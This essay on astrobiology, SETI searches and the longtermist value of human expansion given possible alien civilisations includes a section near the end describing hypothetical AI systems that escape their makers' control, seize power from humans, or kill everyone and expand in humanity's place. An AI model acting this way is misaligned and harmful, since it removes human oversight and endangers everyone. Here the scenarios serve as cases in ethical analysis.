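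Chemistry without life can also make these minerals. But making greigite this way usually takes temperatures well above 100°C, and Hurowitz and colleagues found no sign that the rock had ever been that hot. They call the spots a potential biosignature, meaning that life might explain them but more evidence is needed.

New results in June 2026 established the presence of organic carbon much more firmly, but not its origin. Thompson (2026), in *NASA Mars rover finds record-breaking trove of organic molecules*, reports that rover data confirm large, complex carbon molecules in the same rock formation. Gohd (2026), in *Did NASA just find evidence of ancient life on Mars?*, describes hundreds of detections of organic material in two mudstones. According to Inyama (2026), in *A Mars rover found organic carbon just sitting on a rock*, the carbon could come from life or from ordinary chemistry, and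 only samples returned to Earth can settle the question. The core that Perseverance drilled from Cheyava Falls is still on Mars.

Even definite fossils on Mars might not show that life began twice. Asteroid impacts have thrown rocks from Mars to Earth, and microbes could have travelled inside one, so Martian life might be related to ours. Biologists would need evidence of a different chemistry to count it as a second origin, and that evidence may not survive in rock billions of years old.

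### A disputed gas on K2-18b

K2-18b is a planet about 8.6 times as massive as Earth, orbiting a red dwarf 124 light years away. When it passes in front of its star, some starlight shines through its atmosphere, and each gas there absorbs particular wavelengths. Astronomers using the James Webb Space Telescope have found methane and carbon dioxide this way. In 2025, a Cambridge team led by Nikku Madhusudhan also reported signs of dimethyl sulfide (DMS) or a closely related gas. Most DMS in Earth's air comes from marine plankton. The signal reached about three standard deviations, whereas physicists usually want five before they announce a discovery.

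Stevenson, Lustig-Yaeger and colleagues (2025), in *K2-18b Does Not Meet The Standards of Evidence For Life*, assessed the claim with five questions that astrobiologists had drawn up for such cases:

1. Is the signal real?
2. Have researchers identified its source correctly?
3. Could something other than life produce it?
4. Would life plausibly produce it in that environment?
5. Is there independent evidence?

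Stevenson and colleagues thought the claim failed at the first question. Readings from neighbouring parts of the telescope's detector differed by 663 parts per million on average, while the features in the planet's spectrum were about 250 parts per million. When they combined the readings in larger groups to reduce this problem, 87.5 per cent of their analyses did not favour DMS or the related gas.

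The Cambridge team has since produced better evidence that the signal is real. Binet, Madhusudhan and colleagues (2026), in *A Homogeneous Survey of JWST MIRI Transmission Spectra of 10 Exoplanets*, reasoned that a faulty instrument should produce similar patterns whichever planet it observes. The spectra of K2-18b and two other fairly cool planets of similar size resembled one another, but not those of seven hot or giant planets. This suggests that molecules are responsible for the signal, although the comparison rests on a single observation of each planet.

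The second question remains open. Binet and colleagues tested more than 150 molecules, and ten fitted both of the team's own versions of the K2-18b data. The best fit was chloroethane, not DMS. When they added three versions prepared by another group, only DMS, chloroethane and diethyl sulfide fitted all five.

Detecting DMS would not prove that there was life either, since astronomers have found it in a comet and in the gas between stars. Hu, Bello-Arufe and colleagues observed K2-18b four more times at shorter wavelengths and found only marginal signs of DMS (*A water-rich interior in the temperate sub-Neptune K2-18 b revealed by JWST*, 2025). They also identified reactions that could make detectable amounts without life. *Three outstanding physical questions for K2-18 b and other temperate sub-Neptunes* (2026) explains the observations without DMS. According to Binet and colleagues, nobody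 has scheduled another observation of the kind that produced the disputed signal.

K2-18b is also a poor guide to how common life is. *The First Remotely Detected Biosignature May Not Be the Most Common* (2026) points out that the first detection will probably come from a kind of planet that is unusually easy to study. Current telescopes cannot detect biosignatures on an Earth-like planet orbiting a Sun-like star, no matter how many such planets have life.

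### How many lifeless planets would it take?

Future telescopes may be able to study such planets. Angerhausen, Balbi and colleagues (2025), in *What if we find nothing?*, calculated what astronomers could conclude if none of the planets they examined had life. Suppose a fraction η of planets has detectable life. The chance that N planets chosen at random all lack it is:

(1 − η)^N

This chance falls below one in a thousand after 31 planets if η is 20 per cent, and after 66 if η is 10 per cent. Angerhausen and colleagues give higher figures, about 40 and 80, because they also consider people who start out optimistic about alien life and need more evidence to change their minds.

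They then applied their method to two proposed space telescopes, the Large Interferometer for Exoplanets (LIFE) and NASA's Habitable Worlds Observatory. The upper limits in the table have a 99.9 per cent probability of being correct.

| Telescope | Earth-like planets it could examine | Upper limit on η if it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| LIFE, smaller design | 6 | 57% |
| LIFE, larger design | 16 | 28% |
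| Habitable Worlds Observatory | 17 to 20 | 26% to 23% |

These limits assume that astronomers never mistake an inhabited planet for a lifeless one. If 20 per cent of the apparently lifeless planets have life, the best estimate of η can never fall below 20 per cent, however many planets astronomers examine. Angerhausen and colleagues found that an error rate of 5 per cent weakens these limits more than learning that half of the planets did not belong in the sample, because observing more planets makes up for the excluded planets but not for the errors.

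A search can easily miss life. Earth had microbes for more than a billion years before much oxygen built up in its air, so an astronomer looking for oxygen then would have missed them. Angerhausen and colleagues therefore recommend asking how many planets have an observable feature, such as oxygen and methane together, instead of how many have life. That question is easier to answer but less informative.

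Finding no life in a perfect search of 80 planets would set an upper limit of 10 per cent on the share of habitable planets with life. If the galaxy has a billion habitable planets, that limit still allows up to 100 million with life. The result would rule out only the highest plausible rates of abiogenesis.

### Waste heat from whole galaxies

Large-scale technology should be easier to see than microbes. A civilisation that captures starlight must eventually release that energy as heat, or its machines would keep getting hotter. Machines at around room temperature would give off most of that heat as infrared light, and NASA's WISE satellite has mapped the whole sky in infrared.

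Griffith, Wright and colleagues used the WISE maps to examine about 100,000 relatively nearby galaxies in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2015). In this survey, called G-HAT, they found no galaxy that turned more than 85 per cent of its starlight into heat of this kind. Fifty of the galaxies could be turning more than half of their starlight into such heat, but dust around newborn stars can have the same effect. Garrett later checked the most suspicious galaxies with radio telescopes. Most of them emitted about as much radio as dusty, star-forming galaxies should, so their infrared light probably comes from dust.

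The formula for planets also works for galaxies. If about one nearby galaxy in 14,000 had almost all its starlight captured, G-HAT would have had a 99.9 per cent chance of including at least one. This strongly limits how common civilisations that take over whole galaxies can be, but it does not rule out more modest ones. A civilisation that enclosed a billion of the Milky Way's stars would capture only about 1 per cent of the galaxy's light, and dust blocks much more than that. A fast-expanding civilisation could also have taken over one of the survey's more distant galaxies since the light we see left it, hundreds of millions of years ago.

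### Dyson spheres around single stars

Astronomers have also looked around individual stars for Dyson spheres, a term that covers Dyson swarms and similar structures. In *Project Hephaistos*, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) searched about five million stars for any with normal visible light but too much infrared. They discarded young stars, which often have warm dust around them, and were left with seven red dwarfs, labelled A to G. In these systems, 7 to 17 per cent of the total energy seemed to come out as infrared.

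The WISE images were too blurred to show whether the infrared came from the stars. In *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates*, Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2024) found radio sources close to A, B and G. Red dwarfs rarely give off detectable, steady radio waves, so these sources were probably distant galaxies almost directly behind the stars. In *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026) then checked older images of nine candidates, including H, I and J, which were added later.

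Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, used the James Webb telescope to look at D and E. The images show a second object about one arcsecond (1/3,600 of a degree) from each star, and the spectra of these objects show that they are galaxies billions of light years away. A Dyson sphere at the temperature the team expected would be too close to its star for the telescope to separate the two. Neither star gives off a clear excess of infrared.

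| Candidates | Evidence that a background galaxy is responsible |
|---|---|
| D, E | Conclusive: the galaxy is visible in Webb images |
| B, C | Strong, from older images and, for B, a radio source |
| A, G | Suggestive: a radio source nearby |
| H, J | Marginal |
| F, I | None obvious so far |

Ren and colleagues had listed D and E among the candidates with no obvious contamination, so the lack of obvious contamination for F and I is little reason to suspect a Dyson sphere.

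Zackrisson and colleagues also worked out why the 2024 search had underestimated chance alignments between stars and background galaxies. Suazo and colleagues calculated that a suitable background galaxy would appear close enough to about 12 stars in every million. They applied this rate only to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the longer infrared wavelengths, which gives two or three cases. But WISE may have detected some of those stars at these wavelengths only because a background galaxy added its light. Applying the rate to all five million stars gives about 60 cases. This is an overestimate, because other checks would have removed some of them, but chance alignments could still easily account for the seven candidates.

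Even with these candidates eliminated, some of the five million stars could still have Dyson spheres. Astronomers discard any star whose infrared light might come from dust, and a real sphere could look like a dusty star. The sample also covers at most one in 20,000 of the Milky Way's stars.

### Radio signals

Radio searches can detect much smaller technology, but only if its signal reaches Earth while a telescope is pointed at the source. In 2017, Enriquez and colleagues reported a search of 692 nearby stars for Breakthrough Listen, a project that looks for alien signals. They pointed the telescope alternately at each star and away from it, because a signal that appears in both positions must come from human technology. Eleven signals passed the first tests, but all of them looked like interference from Earth on closer inspection.

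The search could have detected a transmitter about as powerful as Earth's strongest radars if it was on almost constantly, aimed at us and transmitting between 1.1 and 1.9 gigahertz. If more than about 0.4 per cent of nearby stars had such a transmitter, the search would have had at least a 95 per cent chance of finding one.

Radio searches have covered only a tiny fraction of the plausible signals. In *How Much SETI Has Been Done?* (2018), Wright, Kanodia and Lubar described the possibilities with eight quantities, including position in space, frequency, transmitter power and how often the signal repeats. They estimated that radio searches had covered about 6 parts in 10¹⁸ of the total, which is like examining one large hot tub of water from all of Earth's oceans. The fraction depends on the limits chosen for each quantity. The chance of success could be much higher than this fraction if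 signals were common, just as a hot tub of seawater would be enough to find something that lived everywhere in the sea.

Later searches have hardly changed this picture. Space Daily's *The search for alien radio signals from K2-18b* (2026) describes a search of that planet over a full orbit with two large groups of radio telescopes, the Very Large Array and MeerKAT. The astronomers checked more than twenty million radio detections and found none that came from the planet. We can learn little from this about microbes, which do not transmit, and it rules out only a few of the ways a civilisation might transmit.

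### Ways a populated sky could look empty

One proposal is that aliens know about humanity and deliberately leave it alone. John Ball called this the zoo hypothesis in 1973. According to Ivliev, the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had already suggested that advanced civilisations might regard humanity as not yet ready for contact.

The difficulty is that every civilisation that could reach us would have to cooperate. If a thousand civilisations each independently had a 99 per cent chance of leaving us alone, the chance that all of them did so would be about one in 23,000. A single dominant civilisation could avoid this problem by forcing the others to leave us alone.

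The strong form of the zoo hypothesis, in which aliens hide perfectly, predicts the same observations as an empty universe, so no search can tell the two apart. A weaker version, in which aliens only stay out of the Solar System, can be tested because they would have no reason to hide what they build in other galaxies. The G-HAT search counts against this version if such aliens build on the scale of galaxies.

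Civilisations might also be dormant. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković proposed this in 2017 as the aestivation hypothesis, named after the summer sleep of some animals. The minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information is proportional to the temperature of the surroundings. Space is now about three degrees above absolute zero and will eventually be about 10³⁰ times colder. A civilisation that wanted to do as much computing as possible might therefore save its energy until then and get about 10³⁰ times as much computing from it.

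Bennett, Hanson and Riedel objected in 2019 that this gain is an illusion. A computer can transfer its disorder to other matter that is not yet fully disordered, rather than release it into the background of space. Plenty of such matter exists today, and the transfer is no more efficient later, so there is no reason to wait.

The dormancy hypothesis has testable consequences. A sleeping civilisation would want to keep its resources, so it might leave machines to stop matter from escaping and to stop newcomers from using it. Astronomers see many galaxies losing gas, which is some evidence against such machines. Stars also burn hydrogen everywhere, but this is weaker evidence because fusion releases less than 1 per cent of the energy in hydrogen's mass, so a sleeping civilisation might not think the loss worth preventing. If humans began to settle other stars and nobody interfered, that would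 be further evidence against the hypothesis.

Under Ivliev's quiet expansion hypothesis, alien machines are hard to see because they are small, so they need not be hiding or dormant. Suppose the galaxy had a billion outposts, the top of Ivliev's range, and each used one square kilometre of solar collectors about as far from its star as Earth is from the Sun. Together they would give off about one 280-millionth as much energy as the Sun. No waste-heat survey could detect that.

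Ivliev expresses the case for building such outposts as backups in a formula. If p is the chance of a disaster that destroys everything in one place, V is the value of what would be lost, and c is the cost of the backups, then building them is rational when:

pV > c

However, backups help only against disasters that do not reach them, and self-replicating machines could create new dangers. Sagan and Newman warned that such machines might spread out of control, and civilisations might avoid them for that reason. Ivliev replies that a civilisation could strictly limit copying or send probes that do not copy themselves.

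The quiet expansion hypothesis makes the clearest predictions of the three. If such expansion reached our part of the galaxy long ago, there may be small, inactive machines on the Moon, on asteroids or in stable orbits. There may also be weak, brief radio signals, or unexplained lights on the night sides of planets. Finding a single alien machine would be decisive, but few people have looked. Even the sharpest images from orbit show little smaller than half a metre, so they cannot rule out a ten-kilogram probe on the Moon. Ivliev accepts that quiet expansion is hard to distinguish from absence.

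### What the silence is evidence for

The table gives the rough probability that these searches would have found nothing under several hypotheses. The first four estimates are based on the number of galaxies in G-HAT and the number of stars in the 2017 radio search.

| If this were true | Chance that the searches would have found nothing |
|---|---|
| One nearby galaxy in 1,000 has almost all its starlight captured | Practically 0 |
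| One nearby galaxy in 100,000 does | 37% |
| One nearby star in 100 has a strong, constant transmitter of the kind the search could detect | 0.1% |
| One nearby star in 10,000 does | 93% |
| Every Earth-like planet around another Sun-like star has microbes | Close to 100% |
| The galaxy has a billion small machine outposts, none of them near the Sun | Close to 100% |

Anyone planning to send probes to other galaxies therefore has strong evidence that very few nearby galaxies contain galaxy-wide engineering, but almost no evidence about whether those galaxies contain microbes or quiet civilisations.

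## Whether others would use the resources if we did not

Bostrom counts the energy of unsettled stars as wasted until humanity arrives. If other civilisations would eventually use that energy, much less of it would be wasted if we did not. We cannot find out whether they would by searching for them now, because they may be too far away for their light to have reached us, or may not have arisen yet.

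The researcher Maxime Riché set out the implications in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* (2025). The argument runs as follows:

1. If humanity never expanded, other expanding civilisations would take most of the resources it would have used.
2. They would do about as much good with those resources as humanity would.
3. Humanity's expansion therefore adds much less value than the size of its territory suggests. Preventing human extinction also does less for the far future than it seems to.

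Let r be the share of humanity's resources that others would recover, and let s be the value they would get from each unit, compared with what humanity would get. As a share of the total value of humanity's territory, expansion then adds:

1 − rs

The table uses two estimates of r, 64 and 84 per cent, and assumes that humanity's own expansion would be good.

| Value of others' use compared with ours | Added if others recover 64% | Added if others recover 84% |
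|---|---|---|
| Equally good | 36% | 16% |
| Half as good | 68% | 58% |
| Worthless | 100% | 100% |
| Half as harmful as ours is good | 132% | 142% |
| As harmful as ours is good | 164% | 184% |

The added value can exceed 100 per cent if humanity also keeps resources from a civilisation that would do harm with them. But if others recovered 84 per cent of the resources and used them more than 19 per cent better than humanity would, humanity's expansion would make the universe worse.

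### How much would others recover?

If civilisations are so rare that humanity is the only one within reach, nobody else would use the resources we left. If civilisations are common, others would use nearly all of them, but humanity would not have got much anyway. Nobody knows how common civilisations are, so any estimate of r has to average over many possible universes, and it depends heavily on how much weight each one gets.

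That choice involves a dispute about how to make decisions. As Kment explains in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, under causal decision theory you judge an option by what you believe it would cause, and under evidential decision theory you judge it by what it is evidence for. The two usually give the same answer, but they can differ if someone else is certain to choose as you do.

In a large enough universe, there should be exact copies of you, with the same memories, on planets just like Earth, who also see no sign of aliens. Tristan Cook's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2022) cites an estimate that the nearest copy is about 10 to the power of 10²⁹ metres away. You cannot influence a copy at that distance, but it faces the same choice in the same state of mind, so your decision is practically conclusive evidence of what it decides.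 A decision to protect humanity therefore counts once on the causal view, but once for every copy on the evidential view.

Suppose there are two possible universes, and each is equally likely.

| | Sparse universe | Crowded universe |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies of humanity | 1 | 1,000 |
| Galaxies each copy would hold | 100 | 10 |
| Of those, galaxies that others would otherwise take | 0 | 9 |

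Two people can agree about what each universe is like and how probable it is, yet reach different values of r because only one of them counts the copies. The person who ignores the copies expects humanity to gain 55 galaxies on average, of which others would otherwise have taken 4.5, so r is 8 per cent. The person who counts them has 100 galaxies at stake in the sparse universe and 10,000 in the crowded one. Others would otherwise have taken 9,000 of those 10,100 galaxies, so r is 89 per cent.

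The number of copies of us rises as civilisations become more common, but only up to a point. Beyond that, settlers would already have reached most planets like Earth, and hardly anyone would see an empty sky. Counting copies therefore gives the most weight to universes that are fairly crowded but still have room for people like us.

Someone who accepts causal decision theory and the self-indication assumption (SIA) will also get 89 per cent. Under SIA, the crowded universe is 1,000 times as probable as the sparse one because it has 1,000 times as many people in our situation. Reaching the low figure therefore requires rejecting both SIA and evidential reasoning. Someone who accepts both should be careful not to count the copies twice.

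### Where 64 and 84 per cent come from

The lower figure comes from Finnveden's *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* (2019). Finnveden started with Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's ranges, adjusted them to make life rarer, and nearly ruled out any universe in which another civilisation should already have reached the Milky Way. Finnveden then weighted the remaining possibilities by how many copies of humanity each implies.

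Finnveden simulated the spread of civilisations at 80 per cent of light speed, using about 100,000 points to represent some 400 billion galaxies. On average, other civilisations reached 95 per cent of the affectable universe before humanity could. Without humanity, others would eventually have taken 64 per cent of the 5 per cent that humanity reached first, and the other 36 per cent would have stayed empty. Humanity's absence would therefore leave only about 1.8 per cent of the affectable universe unused. The 64 per cent figure ranged from about 50 to 80 per cent under different assumptions about travel speed and when planets form.

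Cook built a more detailed model that includes hard steps and the possibility that small stars are unsuitable for life. For someone who wants to maximise total welfare, each possible universe gets a weight equal to the product of three numbers:

- its starting probability
- the number of copies of us whose civilisations go on to expand
- the volume each of those civilisations would eventually hold

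Multiplying by volume matters because a copy that can influence only one solar system has less at stake than one whose descendants will fill thousands of galaxies. The multiplication also removes most of the pessimism that Olson and Ord derived from SIA. SIA favours universes in which civilisations like ours rarely expand, but decisions in those universes seldom affect much territory, so the two effects roughly cancel.

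Cook concludes that people who want to maximise total welfare should act as if about 40 expanding civilisations will arise in a volume the size of the affectable universe, while people who care about average welfare should act as if there are probably none. Even a large human population would hardly change the average in a universe full of other people, so the decisions of people who care about the average matter most if humanity is alone. Under Cook's middle set of starting assumptions, someone who cares about the average should give 89 per cent of the weight to humanity being alone in the observable universe, and someone who cares about the total should give it 0.2 per cent. The share of resources we should assume others would use if we did not therefore depends on ethics as well as decision theory.

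In March 2025, Riché combined the two studies for an EA Forum debate about whether to prioritise preventing extinction or improving the future.

| Weight given to each possible universe | r from Finnveden's estimates | r from Cook's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability × our resources (causal, without SIA) | Probably under 1% | Probably under 50% |
| Starting probability × exact copies (SIA) | Probably just over 64% | 90% |
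| Starting probability × exact copies × our resources (evidential) | 64% | 84% |

The 84 per cent figure is approximate, because Riché got it by measuring areas on one of Cook's graphs. The first row shows that the premise of recovery mostly fails under causal reasoning without SIA, though on Cook's estimates others might still recover a substantial share. In an exchange Riché quotes, Toby Ord says humanity is more likely than not to be alone in the affectable universe, but he considers the alternative plausible enough to analyse.

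In an earlier analysis, Reducing Suffering's *Ranking explanations of the Fermi paradox*, Brian Tomasik also counted linked decisions and reached a similar practical answer. He concluded in 2015 that people should act more or less as though planets like Earth were rare, but not extraordinarily so.

### Should copies count?

Philosophers have not settled which decision theory is right. The best-known test is Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor lets you take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. The closed box contains $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Taking only the closed box is evidence that it contains the $1 million, but its contents are already fixed, so taking both gets you $1,000 more either way. Kment thinks that cases like this support causal decision theory, that other cases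 support evidential decision theory, and that we need a new theory to handle them all.

Riché suggests that people who are unsure which theory is right can add up what is at stake under each one. Since there may be an enormous number of copies, their choices would then depend almost entirely on the evidential theory. But they could end up following a theory they consider 99 per cent likely to be false, just because the stakes are larger under it. Riché acknowledges that the method is not fully rigorous.

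The size of the universe is another difficulty. A small universe would probably contain no exact copies of us. An infinite one could contain infinitely many whether civilisations are rare or common, so comparing the number of copies would not favour either possibility. Finnveden and Cook both work with a very large but finite region and hope that the result also holds for an infinite universe.

Our decisions might also be linked to those of people who are not exact copies of us. A comment on Finnveden's post compares a theory on which only Earth has life, and was certain to have it, with one on which every planet has a 50 per cent chance of life. SIA favours the Earth-only theory by two to one, because it makes people exactly like us twice as likely. An evidential reasoner who counts everyone who thinks similarly would strongly favour the theory with life on half of all planets. Riché argues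 that counting such people would raise r above 84 per cent.

However, the argument can be undermined if our decisions are linked to those of civilisations that merely reason like us. These civilisations could be our neighbours, unlike exact copies of us, which are much too far away to compete for the same stars. If humanity left other galaxies alone for ethical reasons, that would be evidence that similar neighbours will do the same, so fewer of them would come to take what we left. The argument is therefore stronger for an accident, such as a pandemic that kills everyone, than for a deliberate choice not to expand.

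### Would others use the resources as well as we would?

Riché starts from the idea that humanity is probably typical. If we know nothing that distinguishes our civilisation from others, we should expect it to do about as much good with each star as they would. We can see that humans are unusual in some ways, but we may have no idea how those differences will affect what our descendants do in a billion years.

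*The Convergent Path to the Stars*, also by Riché, adds that competition would make the founders of expanding civilisations more alike than intelligent beings in general. It describes a series of contests:

- Forms of life compete to produce expanding civilisations first. Riché expects life based on carbon and water to win.
- Planets that stay habitable for billions of years produce most of these civilisations.
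- On each planet, one species comes to dominate. It is probably social, lives on land, and learns well from others.
- Regions, countries and companies then compete for wealth and technology, until a small group controls the most advanced AI.

Civilisations that win early would also hold the most territory, so their values would have the greatest effect on what happens to the universe.

These contests may explain why expanding civilisations would have similar abilities, but they are weaker evidence that they would have similar values. A species needs cooperation to build spacecraft, but it could cooperate through loyalty to its own group and care nothing for outsiders. The evidence for the later contests also comes almost entirely from human history, so we cannot tell from it how often they would turn out differently elsewhere. Riché describes the post as a short case for similarity that does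 not review the arguments against it.

One argument for preferring human expansion, which Riché quotes from Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, is that values depend on accidents of biology and culture. If there are moral truths that any intelligent species can discover, aliens may be as likely to find them as we are. But if what is good depends on what humans would want after careful reflection, our descendants have a better chance of producing it. However, such accidents could also separate us from our descendants, whose values we might not recognise after a billion years of change.

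People also disagree about whether humans are unusually compassionate. In the same collection of quotations, Tomasik thinks they plausibly are, since chimpanzees or killer whales might have built a crueller civilisation. But Tomasik adds that minds modelled on ours might suffer more, in ways we would recognise as suffering, than the minds aliens would create. Anthony DiGiovanni points out that humans have extended moral concern to strangers and some animals, but have also carried out genocides and built factory farms. Because we have only one species to study, we cannot tell from these examples whether humanity is better or worse than average.

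Tyler John, a researcher who took part in the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week*, objected that people have some control over humanity's future and none over what aliens do. Riché replied that the claim of similarity is about the average value of each civilisation's future, not who controls it. Aliens can influence their own futures too, so our ability to influence ours does not make humanity better than average. But it does give us a reason to focus on improving humanity's future, since that is the one we can change.

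Another participant asked which human future we should compare with an alien one. If people could make humanity's future much better or much worse, it seems arbitrary to assume that aliens will match its present expected value. Riché agrees that this matters if we can predict the effects of our actions, but thinks we can seldom predict them well enough for the difference to be large.

In a later calculation, Riché assumes that others would get 90 per cent as much value from each unit of resources as humanity would. If they would recover 84 per cent of the resources humanity left unused, the net gain from humanity's expansion is about 25 per cent of the value it creates. But Riché's 80 per cent range for others' efficiency runs from a quarter of humanity's to twice as much. Across that range, the result goes from a net gain of 79 per cent to a net loss of 68 per cent, with the loss arising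 because humanity would displace civilisations that would have done more good.

The formula also leaves out how civilisations affect each other. Finnveden calculates that, if humanity expands, about 1.7 per cent of the affectable universe will be within reach of two civilisations instead of one. The two might trade, which could benefit both, or fight over the shared region. Cook finds that if conflict is likely enough, people who want to maximise total welfare should act as if humanity is alone, because they can achieve more when there is nobody to fight.

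### Is an uncontrolled AI like an alien civilisation?

Riché considers releasing an AI that humans cannot control "strongly negative", even if aliens would use the stars about as well as humans. When a participant in the debate asked about this, Riché answered that humanity and alien civilisations are comparable because each may or may not succeed in giving its AI good values. If an uncontrolled AI takes over and expands in humanity's place, humanity has already failed to do this, so we should not expect the AI to do as much good as an average civilisation.

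Suppose, for example, that a territory is worth 100 if its civilisation keeps control of its AI and nothing if it does not. Half of all civilisations keep control, so the average territory is worth 50. If humanity leaves its territory alone, others recover 84 per cent of it, which is worth 42 on average.

| What happens on Earth | Value if nobody else would come | Value if others would recover 84% |
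|---|---|---|
| Humanity expands and keeps control | 100 | 100 |
| An uncontrolled AI expands | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing expands | 0 | 42 |

An uncontrolled AI is no worse for the far future than extinction unless aliens would otherwise reach the stars it takes, in which case it is much worse, because they might have used those stars well. Cook's model counts an uncontrolled AI that expands as an expanding civilisation, so some of the aliens it predicts may be AIs that escaped their makers' control. This lowers the average value of what aliens would do, but an AI known to be out of control is still worse than that average.

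The example assumes that an uncontrolled AI produces nothing of value. If it kept some human values, or created minds that lived good lives, it might do as well as the average alien civilisation. It could also be much worse than nothing. In a passage that Riché quotes, MacAskill points out that an AI whose goals involve great suffering would be far worse than one that fills space with something valueless. The AI's goals would therefore matter even after humans had lost control.

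### Preventing extinction or improving what expands

In the same example, suppose humanity has an even chance of keeping control if it survives and expands. Preventing certain extinction would then add 50 if nobody else would use the resources, but only 8 if aliens would recover 84 per cent of that value. Reducing the risk of extinction by ten percentage points would add 5 or 0.8 respectively. Raising the chance of keeping control by ten points, given that something from Earth will expand, would add 10 in both cases. That is twice as much as the reduction in extinction risk would add without aliens, and 12.5 times as much as it would add with them.

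For this reason, Riché would give less priority to the long-term benefits of preventing nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and more to making sure that whatever expands from Earth has good values. Riché also suggests trying to keep an uncontrolled AI from expanding, which would raise the value in the table from 0 to 42.

Taken literally, the example implies that extinction would be better for the far future whenever humanity's chance of keeping control was below 42 per cent. This threshold is too unreliable to use, because it depends on the disputed choice to count copies, an estimate read from a graph, and a guess about the values of aliens. It also leaves out the harm to everyone who would die.

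The comparison also depends on what counts as extinction. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* describes an AI that takes power from humans but conserves them, much as people conserve giant pandas. Humanity would survive but lose nearly all of its future. An AI might also kill every human and expand in our place. In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), Moorhouse counts such an AI as a survivor and puts the chance that all intelligent life from Earth dies out this century well below 1 per cent. MacAskill puts the chance of passing a point of no return for such life at 1 to 5 per cent. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thinks AI successors would not matter morally. He puts the risk of AI destroying all life on Earth at about 90 per cent unless governments stop its development.

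If humans died out and left no AI behind, another species on Earth might eventually replace them. In the passage Riché quotes, MacAskill suggests that someone could reasonably give a 90 per cent chance that another technological species would evolve here, and a 90 per cent chance that aliens would settle the stars we would have settled. If the two events were independent and the new species expanded into space, there would be a 1 per cent chance that nobody used those stars.

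The philosopher Andreas Mogensen doubts that evolution would produce another culture that builds up technology over generations. The hard-steps model supports this doubt if human-like intelligence was a hard step, because the chance of it evolving again in Earth's remaining 1.1 billion habitable years would then be less than one in five.

Mogensen also suggests we should keep prioritising the prevention of extinction because extinction is permanent, whereas improvements to a civilisation's values could fade long before it reaches other galaxies. MacAskill replies that some group may soon use AI to make its values or institutions permanent, which he thinks is more likely than extinction this century. If that happens, improving those values now could affect everything that later expands from Earth. Without such permanence, the case for working on values instead of survival is much weaker, even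 if aliens would take most of the stars in our absence.

Riché accepts that the argument reduces the long-term value of preventing extinction by at most a factor of about ten. In Bostrom's calculation, the far future is so large that a tenth of it would still outweigh almost anything else. The argument also does not reduce the harm to the more than eight billion people alive today, who would die in an extinction whatever aliens later did with the stars.

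## Which forms of alien life have moral standing

Whether expansion would harm anyone beyond Earth depends on which forms of alien life, if any, have moral standing. Philosophers have long disagreed about what has moral standing on Earth. In *The Moral Status of Extraterrestrial Life* (2012), Erik Persson asks what four of their views imply for life elsewhere.

| View | What has standing on Earth | What follows for alien life | Main difficulty |
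|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropocentrism | Humans only | Aliens have none, unless standing really depends on something like reason or language | Choosing a criterion in order to exclude aliens would be arbitrary |
| Sentientism | Anything that can feel | Any alien that can feel has standing, even a robot | We may be unable to tell what an alien feels |
| Biocentrism | Every living thing | Microbes have standing | Nothing seems to matter to a microbe |
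| Ecocentrism | Species and ecosystems as well as organisms | Anything from protecting lifeless worlds to excluding all alien life | Nothing seems to matter to a species or an ecosystem |

Ecocentrists disagree about which forms of alien life have moral standing because they disagree about why ecosystems matter. Holmes Rolston thinks that anything nature has formed, including Jupiter, deserves respect. Aldo Leopold's land ethic starts from the kinship and interdependence of life on Earth, so unrelated aliens would not belong to its moral community.

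Persson favours sentientism. On this view, ethics is about how our actions affect others in ways that matter to them, and things can matter only to a being that can feel.

### Microbes

The astrobiologist Charles Cockell argues that microbes matter for their own sake. The usual argument for this view is that every organism pursues goals. A bacterium swimming towards food seems to have an interest in reaching it, whether or not it feels anything. Persson replies that moving towards something is different from caring about the result.

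Biocentrism also seems impossible to live by, since people kill microbes whenever they wash their hands. Cockell accepts that nobody could put the principle fully into practice, and Persson answers that a principle nobody can follow is not an ethical principle. This objection is weaker for alien microbes, because people can easily leave microbes on another planet alone.

*The Cosmic Significance of Directed Panspermia* (Sivula, 2022) describes two of Cockell's thought experiments. In the first, you must create either a planet with life or one without, and in the second, you must destroy one or the other. Cockell expects most people to create the living planet and destroy the lifeless one. That would suggest that living planets are more valuable, but not that any microbe has moral standing. You might prefer the living planet because it is more interesting, or because animals could evolve there.

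The planetary scientist Christopher McKay argues that microbes on Mars would have a right to go on existing even if their extinction would benefit life from Earth. If they had originated separately from Earth life, he thinks people should warm the planet to help them flourish. According to Centauri Dreams' *The Ethics of Directed Panspermia*, McKay, Paul Davies and Pete Worden extend the same concern to planets around other stars, and hold that nobody should introduce life to a planet that already has it. But no search can prove a planet lifeless, because a few microbes could always have escaped notice.

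Other life-centred views give aliens much less protection. In *Life-Centered Ethics, and the Human Future in Space* (2009), Michael Mautner argues that humans have a duty to spread life. All organisms behave as if they were trying to survive and reproduce. Mautner reasons that anything that behaves in every observable way as though it had a purpose effectively has that purpose, so the purpose of life is to live. He concludes that humans share this purpose and should therefore fill as much of space with life as they can. He proposes measuring success in kilogram-years, where one kilogram-year is one kilogram of living matter existing for one year.

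Mautner's argument is weakest where it moves from what organisms do to what people should do. Cancer cells also behave as if they were trying to multiply, and nobody has a duty to help them. He also values a particular kind of life, in which genes code for proteins that help to copy the genes. Alien life might work differently. In *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness* (2026), Jeremy Pober and Eric Schwitzgebel discuss organisms that live in sulphuric acid instead of water and make heavy use of silicon. Someone who wants to maximise life like ours might replace such organisms with Earth microbes and count the result as progress.

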